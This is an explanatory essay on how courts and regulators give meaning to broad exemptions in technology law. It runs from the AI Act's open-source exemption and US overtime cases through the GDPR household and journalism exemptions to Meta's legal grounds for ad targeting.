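# How broad exemptions in technology law get their meaning from enforcement, and what that predicts for AI law

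## What makes an exemption broad, and who decides what it means?

Laws that regulate technology usually impose wide duties and then release some people, products or activities from them through exemptions. The European Union's data protection law, for instance, exempts what people do with personal data in their private and household lives. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (the AI Act), which sets duties for those who build, sell and use AI systems, exempts certain research, personal and open-source uses. Legislatures tend to write exemptions in a few general words, and regulators, companies and courts then spend years, sometimes decades, arguing over whom the words cover.

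Article 2(12) of the AI Act is a good example. According to the text reproduced in *Article 2* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Act exempts AI systems "released under free and open-source licences", unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's bans or transparency duties. These licences let anyone use, study, change and pass on the software. Suppose a student writes a program that sorts holiday photographs and puts it online under such a licence. Suppose a company with thousands of engineers also releases a photo-sorting system under the same licence, because it earns money by hosting the system for paying customers. Both releases fit the wording of Article 2(12).

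The wording sets no conditions on size, revenue or motive. The definition of a provider (the party that develops a system and puts it on the market) doesn't add any, since it covers people and companies alike, "whether for payment or free of charge" (SpringLex, *Article 2 Scope*, 2024). A judge could follow the plain words and exempt both releases. Another could start from the purpose, which *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Linux Foundation Europe, 2025) describes as promoting research, innovation and growth, and conclude that a paid hosting business is more than a release under an open licence. The text is compatible with either reading, and this kind of breadth comes mostly from conditions that the drafters left out.

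A scope definition, meaning a defined term that decides whether a law applies at all, can have the same effect as an exemption. The EU could have defined "AI system" to leave out open-source software, and the student and the company would be in the same position they are in now. American telecommunications law did much of this through definitions, and for years the duties of internet providers depended on which defined service they were selling. A company's lawyers can argue that the product falls outside the definition or, alternatively, that it falls inside but is exempt. The difference matters mainly in court, where the party claiming an exemption usually has to prove that it qualifies, and some judges read exceptions more narrowly than definitions.

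### Rules and standards

The usual explanation for why legislatures leave so much open comes from the legal economist Louis Kaplow, whose *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when a law gets its content. A rule has its content before anyone acts, whereas a standard gets much of its content when a court or agency applies it to something that has already happened. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) illustrates the difference with driving. A posted speed limit is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, which Montana tried from 1995 to 1998, is a standard.

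Rules cost more to write than standards, because lawmakers have to work out the answers in advance. Standards cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the judge who applies them later. Let F be the extra cost of writing a rule, a the cost of applying a standard to one case, b the lower cost of applying a rule to one case, and n the number of cases that arise before the rule goes out of date. The rule is cheaper when n × (a − b) is greater than F. If a rule costs an extra €1 million to write and saves €500 a case (invented figures), it pays for itself after 2,000 cases. Rare conduct doesn't produce enough cases to recover the extra cost. Fast-changing conduct may not either, since lawmakers have to pay F again each time the technology changes.

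Kaplow's other consideration favours rules. People are more likely to comply with a law when they can easily find out what it requires, so they tend to follow a rule more closely than a standard whose content is decided later. He also separated when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is. For example, a threshold set at a fixed amount of computing is crude but complete on the day it takes effect, whereas a detailed exemption can still depend on one word whose meaning is left for later.

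On this account, general words make sense for a technology that changes as quickly as AI. But they leave people to guess what the law means, and the student in the example, unlike the company, can't pay for a legal opinion or a lawsuit.

Dickinson takes the case for standards further and argues that legislatures should rarely write technology-specific statutes, leaving courts to apply general doctrines such as negligence and fraud. Part of his evidence is that American rulemaking has become so slow and so exposed to litigation that agencies avoid it and turn to guidance and informal enforcement, which are less transparent. He seems right about the incentive. His confidence in courts is harder to share fully, because a court can rule only when somebody brings it a case, and that can take a very long time even when the words at issue are ordinary English.

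### The routes to a settled meaning

An exemption for car dealerships shows how long it can take to settle what an exemption means. It belongs to employment law, but nearly every institution that can give an exemption its meaning has helped interpret this one. The US Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 requires overtime pay after 40 hours a week, but exempts "any salesman, partsman, or mechanic primarily engaged in selling or servicing automobiles" at a dealership. The dispute was over whether this covers service advisors, who meet customers, listen to their complaints about the car and sell them repairs. Justice Clarence Thomas recounted the history in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* (2018).

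Congress first exempted all dealership employees in 1961, then narrowed the exemption to three named occupations in 1966 and enacted the present wording in 1974. An amendment is the strongest of the routes because it binds everyone, including judges, but it also depends most on politics.

The Department of Labor then published its own reading, in 1970, and left service advisors out of the exemption. Guidance of this kind, a regulator's published view of a law, does not bind courts, but companies follow it because officials enforce according to it. In July 2025 the European Commission published similar guidance on a neighbouring open-source exemption in the AI Act, which frees providers of some general-purpose AI models from part of their duties. The guidelines reserve that exemption for models that nobody monetises and whose architecture, parameters and usage information are public, according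 to *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, from the civil-society project CADE. That would separate the student from the company fairly clearly. The law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* that the guidelines are not binding, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission has also committed to revisiting them in light of enforcement and court rulings, the trade site PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

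Two federal appeals courts rejected the Department's reading of the dealership exemption, one in 1973 and the other in 1976. An appeals court's rulings bind lower courts only in its own region, so judges elsewhere were free to disagree. The Department still changed its position nationwide, accepting in a 1978 opinion letter that service advisors were exempt in most cases. It kept that view for 33 years, during which Congress amended the surrounding section nearly a dozen times without changing the exemption.

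The question was settled in practice until 2011, when the Department reversed itself and issued a rule that again excluded service advisors from the exemption. Advisors at a Mercedes-Benz dealership in California sued for back pay the next year. The case went to the Supreme Court twice before the Justices decided, in 2018, that the advisors were exempt under wording that was by then 44 years old. A meaning that depends on an agency's acquiescence can become unsettled whenever the agency changes its position.

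Three further routes matter a good deal in technology law and played no part in the dealership dispute.

A regulator can order a named company to stop doing something, or fine it. That decision binds the company unless a court overturns it. Competitors are free to ignore it, but they will usually read it as a forecast of how the regulator would treat them.

A consent order is a settlement in which a company accepts an American agency's terms, usually without admitting a violation. It binds the company that signs it, but it sets no precedent because no judge has tested the agency's view of the law. Lawyers advising other firms still study such orders closely.

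In the EU, a national court hearing a case can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union for a preliminary ruling on what a provision of EU law means. The Court of Justice interprets the provision, and the national court applies that interpretation to the facts. The ruling binds the court that asked, and courts in all the member states then follow it. It also normally applies from the day the provision took effect, so a company can learn that it was never exempt. A question from a small local court can therefore settle a provision's meaning across the EU, whereas American litigants may have to wait for appeals courts to disagree and for the Supreme Court to agree to hear a case.

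### How much an agency's reading counts in the United States

When the dealership case first reached the federal appeals court for California, in 2015, the judges found the exemption ambiguous and deferred to the Department's 2011 rule. They were applying *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), in which the Supreme Court had upheld an environmental regulation and set up a two-step test. If Congress had addressed the precise question, its answer controlled. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even one the judges would not have reached themselves. Under a 2005 decision, the agency's reading could even displace an earlier court's, unless that court had found the statute unambiguous. The Supreme Court abandoned the test on 28 June 2024, by six votes to two in the lead case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loper Bright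 Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires the reviewing court to decide "all relevant questions of law". He reasoned that a statute has one best meaning, and that ambiguity does not implicitly delegate power to the agency.

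Agencies keep some influence over what an exemption means. Judges may still find an agency's reading persuasive, especially if the agency adopted it around the time the law was enacted and has kept it since. That preference for consistency would have counted against a reversal like the one in 2011. Older rulings that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* also remain good law. Congress can also expressly let an agency define a term. The U.S. Supreme Court's example was an exemption from overtime law for certain workers who provide companionship to elderly or infirm people, "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary". In such cases the agency decides what the words mean, and the court checks that it has stayed within the limits of its authority and reasoned properly.

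### Narrow reading and fair reading

Judges also disagree about whether to start by presuming that exemptions are narrow. The appeals court in the dealership case had relied on the principle that courts should read exemptions from the Fair Labor Standards Act narrowly. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that principle by five votes to four. Justice Thomas wrote that courts should give the exemptions a "fair reading" because the statute gives no textual indication that they are narrow. He considered the more than two dozen exemptions in that one subsection as much a part of the law's purpose as the overtime requirement. Legislation is a compromise, and a court that narrows the exemptions changes what the legislature agreed to.

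The rest of his argument was about the meaning of words. A salesman sells goods or services, and service advisors sell services. They do not spend most of their time repairing cars, but neither do partsmen, and both sides agreed that partsmen are "servicing" cars. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent, which the legal site FindLaw reprints, argued that Congress had narrowed a blanket exemption to three occupations and that the majority was adding a fourth, at the expense of people who worked at least 55 hours a week. It is hard to say that the narrow-reading principle alone would have changed the result, since the majority thought the text was clear without it, but it could in a closer case.

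*Encino* formally covers only one employment statute, but its reasoning carries over easily to any federal law that doesn't say how to read its exemptions. Neither *Encino* nor *Loper Bright* binds a state court reading a state statute, which matters because American AI laws are mostly state laws.

EU courts start from nearly the opposite position. The Court of Justice interprets exceptions to a general rule strictly, especially when the rule protects a fundamental right. Under its case law, exceptions to data protection may go only as far as is strictly necessary. The reasoning is that a wide exception reduces the rights of people who took no part in any bargain. A strictly interpreted exception can still be broad, however. In a 2008 case about Finnish companies that published people's tax data, the Court repeated the strict-necessity test but read "journalism" broadly, because that exception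 protected freedom of expression, which is also a fundamental right.

Either of these positions could apply to Article 2(12) of the AI Act. The Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, which supports a strict interpretation that would probably leave the hosting company with the full set of duties. But the Act also aims to support innovation, so the company could argue, much as Justice Thomas did, that the open-source exemption is part of the law's purpose.

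## How did the exemption for private use of personal data become so narrow?

Strict interpretation has had one of its clearest effects on an exemption that almost everybody relies on. The Data Protection Directive of 1995, the EU's first general law on personal data, put duties on anyone who decided why and how to record or share information about identifiable people. They needed a legal ground such as consent, they had to inform the people concerned, and they often had to notify a regulator. Article 3(2) exempted processing "by a natural person in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Without it, somebody who kept friends' phone numbers on a home computer would have had the same duties as a bank. Recital 12 gave two examples, correspondence and the keeping of address records. (Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law. They help courts interpret it but impose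 no duties.)

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in May 2018, repeats the exemption word for word in Article 2(2)(c). Its Recital 18 adds to the old one by ruling out any connection to a professional or commercial activity and by listing "social networking and online activity undertaken within the context of such activities" as an example of personal or household activity. By then the Court of Justice (CJEU) had been interpreting the same words for almost fifteen years and had made the exemption very narrow, so the new example covers fewer ordinary posts than a first reading might suggest.

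### A web page, a camera and a set of notes

The CJEU first ruled on the exemption in *Lindqvist* (2003). Bodil Lindqvist, a maintenance worker who also taught religion in the Swedish parish of Alseda, had to set up a home page for a computer course. At the end of 1998 she put up pages for parishioners preparing for their confirmation. The pages also gave mildly humorous descriptions of her and 18 colleagues, including their jobs, hobbies and some telephone numbers, and mentioned that one colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time. Lindqvist hadn't asked her colleagues for permission. She took the pages down as soon as she learned that some were unhappy, but a prosecutor charged her and a district court fined her 4,000 kronor.

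The appeals court asked whether the exemption covered a private home page that anyone with the address could open. In two paragraphs, the Court of Justice inferred from the examples in Recital 12 that the exemption covers activities in the course of private or family life. It said this was "clearly not the case" with publication on the internet, which makes data accessible to "an indefinite number of people". Because the test was the size of the potential audience, it didn't matter that Lindqvist earned nothing from the pages or that most of the information was trivial.

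The European Commission had suggested treating the page as artistic and literary expression, which had its own exemption. It also warned that exempting every non-commercial page would exempt pages written to disparage people, which seems a fair worry. The Court instead applied the law to Lindqvist but held that sanctions had to be proportionate, because the directive's scope was "very wide" and its duties "many and significant". This gave her an argument for a smaller fine.

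In the same judgment, the Court read the directive's rules on transfers more narrowly. It held that loading data onto a web page was not a "transfer" to countries outside the EU. Otherwise, if even one of those countries was found to protect data inadequately, member states would have had to keep all personal data off the internet.

The next case, the CJEU's *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014), concerned a home security camera whose footage was never published. Unknown attackers had targeted Ryneš's family for several years and repeatedly broken the windows of their home, so in October 2007 he fixed a camera under the eaves. It filmed his own entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. The system had no monitor, it recorded over old footage when the disk was full, and only Ryneš could access the recordings. Within days a catapult shot broke another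 window, and the footage helped police to identify two suspects. One of them then asked the Czech data protection office whether the camera was lawful. The office found that Ryneš had broken the law by filming people without their consent, not informing them and not registering the system.

In a case referred by the Czech Supreme Administrative Court, the Court of Justice held that the exemption did not cover a camera that protected a family home but also monitored a public space. The Court applied its strict-necessity test because data protection is part of the fundamental right to private life. It also relied on the word "purely", which it took to mean that being personal was not enough for an activity to qualify. A camera that covers a public space "even partially" points outwards from the owner's private setting, so it falls outside the exemption. The exemption still covered writing letters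 and keeping address books, even if these incidentally concerned other people's private lives.

This extended *Lindqvist* considerably. That ruling depended on who could see the data, and hardly anybody could see Ryneš's recordings. After 2014, pointing a home security camera at a public space was enough to lose the exemption. The Court softened the result by noting that national authorities could take account of Ryneš's interest in protecting his family and property. A camera owner outside the exemption isn't necessarily breaking the law, but has to justify the filming and comply with the law's other duties.

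The exemption then failed to cover handwritten notes. Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland wrote down the names, addresses, beliefs and family circumstances of people they visited, without telling them, as a memory aid for the next visit. In September 2013 the Finnish Data Protection Board prohibited the community from collecting such data unless it followed the law. In *Tietosuojavaltuutettu v Jehovan todistajat* (2018), the CJEU held that preaching to people of other beliefs is by its nature directed outwards. It added that members passed some of the data to their congregations, which kept lists of people who wanted no more visits. This, it held, made the data accessible to "a potentially unlimited number of persons". That last step is hard to follow, because a congregation's list has far fewer readers than a web page.

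The wording of the test also became broader. In *Ryneš* the Court wrote about video surveillance "such as that at issue". Four years later it described *Ryneš* as a rule about any activity that extends, even partially, to a public space. Read literally, the later description could cover a tourist who films a street on a phone, although none of the judgments involved anything so ordinary.

It took the Court eight years from the directive to settle whether the exemption covered web pages, and nineteen to settle whether it covered home cameras. The time between the regulator's decision and the Court's ruling was more than six years in Ryneš and almost five in the Jehovah's Witnesses case.

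### The journalism exemption went the other way

Article 9 of the same directive required member states to exempt processing "carried out solely for journalistic purposes" where this was necessary to reconcile privacy with freedom of expression. The leading ruling on it is the European Court of Justice's *Veropörssi* (2008), usually called *Satamedia*. The case concerned a Finnish newspaper, also named *Veropörssi*, that consisted mostly of tax data. Each year it printed the names and incomes of about 1.2 million people, in alphabetical order by municipality and income bracket. A sister company, Satamedia, sold the same information by text message for about €2 per request. The data came from public tax records, and people could have their entries removed for free.

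The household exemption did not cover the two companies, because they published to everybody. They also could not rely on the information already being public, since a government could otherwise end all protection for data simply by publishing it. The Court defined journalism broadly, however. An activity counts as journalistic if its sole object is "the disclosure to the public of information, opinions or ideas". The person doing it need not work for a media company, may seek a profit and may use any medium.

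That definition is very generous, but the companies still had to pass the strict-necessity test, which the Court left to the Finnish judges. Those judges concluded in 2009 that publishing the whole tax database went beyond journalism. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, found in 2017 that the resulting ban did not violate freedom of expression.

Both exemptions came up again in the CJEU's *Buivids* (2019). Sergejs Buivids filmed police officers in a Latvian police station while he was giving a statement, and posted the video on YouTube. He said he wanted to expose police misconduct. The Latvian data protection agency found that he should have told the officers why he was filming, and asked him to take the video down. The Latvian Supreme Court doubted whether data protection law should cover one recording of officials at work, since its main concern is large-scale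 processing. The CJEU replied that the directive applied to "any operation" on personal data. The household exemption did not apply because anyone could watch the video.

But Buivids could still legally count as a journalist. The Court held that he could qualify even though he wasn't a professional and had published on YouTube, and that he didn't have to prove any misconduct. The Latvian court had to decide whether his sole aim was to inform the public, and then weigh factors such as the contribution to public debate and the way he had obtained the footage to decide whether the journalism exemption was necessary. The judges also warned that not everything published on the internet is journalism. A comment in SCL's *Buivids* (2019), published by a British technology-law society the day after the judgment, raised the possibility that the Court's treatment of domestic use was "a further over-extension".

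Article 85 of the GDPR has since replaced Article 9 and dropped the word "solely". The European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law, says the older case law still matters for Article 85.

On 9 July 2026 the CJEU set an outer limit on the journalism exemption in *ND v Legal Newsdesk Sweden* (2026), which concerned a commercial database of Swedish criminal convictions. According to PPC Land's *CJEU blocks Sweden's GDPR exemption reviving SEK 300,000 damages claim*, the Court found that charging for access to rulings isn't enough to make a business a publisher, and that a country can't use its constitution to take away the remedies the GDPR gives people. The first finding is compatible with *Satamedia*, where the Court had said only that profit doesn't rule journalism out.

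### Does a fundamental right explain the difference?

One explanation is that the Court reads an exemption broadly when the exemption itself protects a fundamental right. This fits *Satamedia*, where the judges gave freedom of expression as their reason for reading the exemption broadly.

The household cases fit less well. Ryneš was protecting his family's life and health. The CJEU accepted that the Jehovah's Witnesses' freedom of religion includes trying to convince others, but held that this did not make their preaching exclusively personal. The household exemption arguably always protects a fundamental right, the private life of the person who keeps the diary or address book. But in these judgments the Court invoked the right to private life only for the people whose data others had recorded.

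So exercising a right isn't enough to qualify for an exemption. The legislature probably has to have written the exemption to protect that right, as it did in Article 9 of the directive. The wording alone doesn't explain much. The Court relied heavily on "purely" in *Ryneš*, yet it applied Article 9 to people who publish for profit despite the word "solely".

Another explanation, that the two exemptions have different consequences, fits about equally well. When the household exemption applies, none of the law does, so the person on the recording has no data protection rights. The CJEU gave this as its reason for strictness in *Buivids*. The journalism exemption lifts duties only where free expression requires it, so a court can define journalism broadly and still protect people when it decides which duties to lift, as the Finnish judges did. The rulings don't show which explanation is right,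 because the one exemption that the Court read broadly both protects a right and leaves part of the law in place.

### Enforcement against individuals

On a literal reading of the case law, anyone who names or shows other people on a public social media account has data protection duties. A friends-only account is probably still exempt under Recital 18 because its audience is limited, but the courts haven't specified how many followers are too many. Very few people with public accounts can be complying. No regulator could check them all, and judging by the public record, regulators seem to act mainly on complaints.

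The strict reading has had its most visible effect on home cameras. Poland's regulator first fined the owner of a private home camera system in 2026, according to Spider's Web's *Nie nagrywaj sąsiadów, bo zabulisz. Podglądanie skończyło się potężną karą* (2026). The owner had recorded the street and the neighbours, and the fine was just over 26,000 zloty (roughly €6,000), according to Do Rzeczy's *Potężna kara za monitoring przy domu. Pierwsza taka w Polsce* (2026). It came eight years after the GDPR took effect and more than eleven after *Ryneš*. The fine is large for a household, but the fact that it was the first suggests that Polish camera owners had faced little risk of one until then.

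Spain appears more willing to fine individuals. A German database of GDPR fines lists two Spanish cases from July 2026 alone. One private person had to pay €6,000 for cameras in the kitchen and living room of a shared flat (Holzhofer (2026), in *6.000 Euro Bußgeld gegen Privatperson*), and another €3,200 for filming tenants in a holiday flat (Holzhofer (2026), in *3.200 Euro Bußgeld gegen Privatperson*). The cameras were indoors, so these cases don't depend on the public-space test. They filmed people in their own home or holiday accommodation, and few would want an exemption for private life to cover such filming.

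Ireland's Data Protection Commission also advises camera owners. Its *Guidance on the use of Domestic CCTV* accepts that home cameras have many legitimate uses, such as security and detecting crime.

Disputes over online posts often start between people who know each other. Lindqvist's colleagues objected to her pages. In May 2020 a district court in the Dutch province of Gelderland ordered a grandmother to remove photographs of her grandchildren from Facebook and Pinterest after her daughter sued, with a penalty of €50 a day, up to €1,000, if she disobeyed. The judge wasn't satisfied that the exemption applied, since strangers might have been able to find the pictures. No regulator was involved. This is perhaps the most realistic example of how the strict reading affects ordinary people who publish online. It gives the person who objects a legal claim, and the person who posted may learn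 of the law only when someone objects.

None of the rulings above concerned a person who pastes a friend's messages into a chatbot. The audience test favours that user, because the text goes to one company and not to the public, and private correspondence has been an example of exempt activity since 1995. Under Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for private processing, so the chatbot's operator can have duties even where its user has none. A person whose camera glasses record passers-by has a weaker claim to the exemption, because their situation is much closer to Ryneš's. The AI Act's separate exemption for people who use AI privately also contains the word "purely".

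## How was it decided whether Meta could target ads without asking for consent?

The household exemption releases people from all of data protection law. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, wanted to escape only the duty to ask users for permission before using their data to choose their ads.

Under Article 6(1) of the GDPR, anyone who processes personal data needs one of six legal grounds. The best known is consent, which people must give freely, for a specific purpose and knowing what they agree to, and which they can withdraw later. The other five grounds let a company process data without asking, so they work as exemptions from the consent requirement. Meta relied on two of them in turn.

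### Two ways around consent

The contract ground covers processing that is "necessary for the performance of a contract" with the person concerned. An online shop can't deliver a parcel without an address, so it would be odd to require consent to use it. But a social network also has a contract with its users, and it writes the terms. If mentioning personalised ads in the terms makes them part of the service, every website funded by advertising can do the same. Users would then have no consent to withdraw, and the GDPR's right to object doesn't apply to this ground.

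The GDPR's legitimate-interests ground covers processing that a company needs for its own legitimate interests or somebody else's, unless the interests or rights of the people concerned override them. Under Recital 47, direct marketing may count as a legitimate interest, and almost any online advertiser could claim to be doing it. People can object to direct marketing, but a company relying on this ground can start with everybody and stop for the few who object, instead of first getting each user's consent.

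### Almost five years on the contract ground

Shortly before the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, Facebook and Instagram changed the legal basis for their advertising from consent to contract. Users had to accept new terms or leave. On the day the law took effect, an Austrian user complained about Facebook and a Belgian user about Instagram, according to SCL's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines Meta Ireland nearly €400 million* (2023). ITPro's *Latest Meta GDPR fine brings 12-month total to more than €1 billion* attributes the complaints to the privacy campaigner Max Schrems. The complainants argued that Meta was forcing users to consent.

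Both complaints went to the Irish Data Protection Commission because Meta has its European headquarters in Ireland, and under the GDPR the regulator of that country leads cross-border cases. In October 2021 the Commission circulated its draft decision on Facebook, which found that Meta had not told users clearly what it did with their data and proposed a fine of at most €36 million. But the Commission accepted the contract ground, because it considered personalised ads central to the deal users made with a free network and therefore part of what the contract promised.

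The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national regulators sit, had said in its 2019 guidance that behavioural advertising is generally not necessary for a contract for online services. The Irish regulator didn't follow this guidance.

Under the GDPR, however, the Board can overrule a lead regulator. The lead regulator must show its draft decision to the other regulators concerned, and if it rejects their objections, the Board settles the dispute by a vote. Ten of the 47 regulators objected to the Irish drafts. On 5 December 2022 the Board decided that personalised ads were not essential to Facebook's service and that Meta could not rely on a contract for them. It told the Irish regulator to add that breach to its decision, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued EDPB Binding Decision 3/2022 on Meta Ireland's Facebook behavioural advertising processing*. Irish Legal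 News' *Facebook facing EU crackdown over personalised ads* reported that the regulator had a month to comply.

The Irish regulator signed the final decisions on 31 December and announced them on 4 January 2023. They fined Meta €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram, and gave it three months to change its practice. In these decisions, the regulator adopted a legal finding that it had argued against. But it did not accept the Board's instruction to open a fresh investigation into how the two platforms used personal data. Law Society of Ireland's *Meta fined €390 million over GDPR breaches* (2023) reported that the regulator would sue the Board over that instruction. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in January 2025. The Board can therefore decide what a provision means in a particular case and can also tell a national regulator to investigate further.

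### Seven months on legitimate interests

In April 2023, as the three months ran out, Meta switched its legal basis to legitimate interests and gave users a form to object. Critics called this "an equally illegal basis", according to *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case* (2023), a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market that had some sympathy with Meta's position on the contract ground.

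Both grounds were decided in a separate case that competition officials had started. In late 2018 Germany's Federal Cartel Office checked with the Irish regulator and others, who confirmed that nobody was investigating facts similar to those in its case, although the complaints about Facebook's advertising were by then several months old. On 6 February 2019 the Office prohibited Meta from combining users' Facebook data with data from its other services and from outside websites without consent. Meta challenged the prohibition, and a German court referred the case to the CJEU, which ruled on 4 July 2023 in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*.

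The judges started from the strict interpretation they had applied to home cameras. Grounds that let a company do without consent "must be interpreted restrictively", and the company must prove that it meets them. For the contract ground, the processing must be "objectively indispensable" to the main purpose of the contract, with no workable and less intrusive alternative. It isn't enough that the contract mentions the processing or that the processing is useful. The German court had asked about personalised content rather than ads. The judges thought users might like such content but didn't need it to use a social network. If the contract ground fails for content, it is unlikely to succeed for advertising.

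For legitimate interests, the judgment applies a test with three steps, and a company must pass all of them:

1. The company pursues a legitimate interest and has told users what it is.
2. It needs the data for that interest. This fails if a less intrusive method would reasonably work as well, or if the company collects more than it needs.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the company's. What they can reasonably expect counts here, as do the scale of the processing, its effect on them and whether they are children.

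Advertising passed the first step because of Recital 47 but failed the third, which weighs the company's interests against those of its users. The CJEU held that users cannot reasonably expect a network to process their data for personalised ads without their consent, even if the network is free, so their interests prevail. National courts normally do this weighing, but on this point the CJEU did it itself.

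The EU's Court of Justice was less categorical about two of Meta's other purposes. It accepted network security as a legitimate interest, but the German court had to check whether Meta needed data from outside Facebook to protect its network. Product improvement might qualify in principle, though the judges doubted that it could justify processing on this scale. Sharing data with the police could not be a legitimate interest of a private company, because it is unrelated to the company's business.

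The judgment also made sensitive data harder to use. Visits to some websites can reveal a person's health, religion or sexual orientation, and the GDPR bans the use of such data unless an exception on a separate list applies. Neither the contract ground nor legitimate interests is on that list. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in one inseparable set, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban.

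It is less clear how far the ruling reaches beyond Meta. noyb, the privacy organisation that Schrems founded, concluded that every company in the EU must let users freely say yes or no to personalised ads. On the day of the judgment, the same post on Truth on the Market warned against hasty readings. The ruling may not reach as far as noyb concluded, because the judges also relied on the extent of Meta's tracking, which covered "a large part – if not almost all" of what users did online. A newspaper that chooses ads based on what its subscribers read on its own site would have a better argument at the third step, though I don't think it would be a safe one.

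Meta didn't change its practice at once. Norway, which applies the GDPR without being an EU member, used an urgency procedure that lets any regulator act within its own borders for up to three months. On 14 July 2023 it banned Meta from targeting ads at Norwegians on either ground. Meta said on 1 August that it intended to ask Europeans for consent, but it didn't comply with the ban, and from mid-August Norway fined it a million kroner (nearly €90,000) a day. In September an Oslo court refused to suspend the ban. Norway then asked the Board for an urgent decision, and on 27 October the Board told the Irish regulator to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area within two weeks. Three days later Meta announced what it would offer users instead.

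### A tennis association and its sponsors

The Court did not always tighten its reading of legitimate interests. In 2018 the Dutch lawn tennis association, the KNLTB, sold its members' contact details to two sponsors, a sports shop and a gambling company, which used them to advertise. The Dutch regulator fined the KNLTB €525,000, taking the view that an interest was legitimate only if a law recognised it, so a purely commercial interest could never qualify.

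In *KNLTB* (C-621/22), decided on 4 October 2024, the Court of Justice rejected that view. It held that a commercial interest can be legitimate without being mentioned in a statute, as long as it isn't contrary to the law. The association still had to pass the other two steps. The Court left those to the judges in Amsterdam, but it pointed out that the association could have asked its members before selling their details, and that people who join a tennis club may not expect to hear from a gambling company.

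The ruling resembles *Satamedia*, although selling tennis players' addresses has a much weaker link to a fundamental right than journalism does. The Court still read the first condition broadly, which suggests that it cared more about the protection left by the other two conditions than about the right behind the exemption. This broad reading also matters for AI, because many developers claim legitimate interests as their legal ground for training models on personal data.

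### Paying not to be tracked

The July 2023 judgment ruled out two grounds for targeting ads without consent. It also said that users must be free to refuse unnecessary processing without having to leave the network, and must be able to get an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". That last phrase started the next dispute. In November 2023 Meta gave its European users a choice between consenting to fully personalised ads and paying €9.99 a month (more on a phone) to see no ads.

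The Board said in an April 2024 opinion that large platforms would in most cases not get valid consent from such a choice. By then the Digital Markets Act also applied. It puts special duties on the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, and the European Commission enforces those duties itself. An academic note, *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), describes the German competition case as a direct inspiration for the Act. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of consent and adds that users who refuse must get a less personalised but equivalent service.

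In April 2025 the Commission found that Meta had broken this rule and fined it €200 million. SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* notes that the finding covers only March to November 2024, when users had just the two choices. Meta had since added a free version with "less personalised" ads, which it says uses 90% less data, according to PPC Land's *Meta's 2026 DMA report reveals WhatsApp ads*. The fine was far below the maximum, which was €15.2 billion according to Barczentewicz's *How will the EU DMA "pay or consent" decision impact Meta's business?*, but the Commission also said the breach might be continuing.

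RTÉ reported that Meta at first offered only limited changes, and that the European Commission warned it of daily fines in June 2025. In December, the Commission announced in *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) that users would get an "effective choice" between full and limited personalisation from January 2026. The paid subscription continues alongside this choice, according to heise online's *DMA*.

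Consumer groups think the new screens still fall short. In *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), BEUC, the umbrella body of Europe's consumer organisations, credits Meta with removing a screen that told people they were "all set" before they had reached the choice that mattered. But it objects that the free, less personalised version still appears only after users have chosen between ads and paying, that "ad breaks" that sound unskippable interrupt this version, and that Meta carries over users' earlier setting, which for most was probably full personalisation. BEUC has an interest in a strict reading, but its complaint about the order of the screens is easy to check from its screenshots. In March 2026, Check My Ads, noyb and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked the Commission for periodic fines (*Open Letter DMA vs Meta*, 2026).

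Meta (2026) told the Commission in its yearly compliance report that it "fundamentally disagrees" with the 2025 decision and has appealed. In March 2026 the appeal was pending, and national data protection regulators had not decided the complaints that BEUC's members filed in February 2024. So the law is settled on whether companies can rely on contract or legitimate interests for advertising like Meta's, but not on what they may charge users who refuse consent.

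### Who gained from the delay?

| Event | Date | Time since the complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Irish draft accepts the contract ground | October 2021 | 3 years 4 months |
| Irish final decisions reject it | 31 December 2022 | 4 years 7 months |
| Court of Justice rules on both grounds | 4 July 2023 | 5 years 1 month |
| Meta starts asking for consent | November 2023 | 5 years 5 months |
| Commission's Digital Markets Act decision | April 2025 | 6 years 11 months |
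| Meta's revised choice screens | January 2026 | 7 years 7 months |

The last two rows concern a law that did not exist in 2018, but the underlying question is still whether users have a real choice, as it was in the original complaints.

Privacy groups, especially noyb, have long argued that slow enforcement amounts to permission. Meta relied on the contract ground for its ads for almost five years, although on the Court's reading it had never covered them. The €390 million in fines looks small for that period. Counting only Facebook's roughly 250 million EU users, it comes to about €1.56 per user, while Meta later asked €9.99 for a single month without ads. The comparison is rough because Meta set that price itself, and it may well exceed what the ads earned.

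Regulators reply that a fine of this size has to survive in court. They must hear the company and the complainants, and in cross-border cases they must also consult regulators abroad. The dates support this only in part. The Irish inquiry took about 40 of the 55 months between the complaints and the final Irish decisions, before the other regulators received a draft. Cooperation and the Board's procedure took roughly 15. The Dutch regulator handled the tennis association's case alone and fined it about a year and a half after the sale, but that case was far simpler, and the Court's ruling still came almost five years after the fine. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission had no lead regulator to wait for and reached its decision 13 months after the duty became binding.

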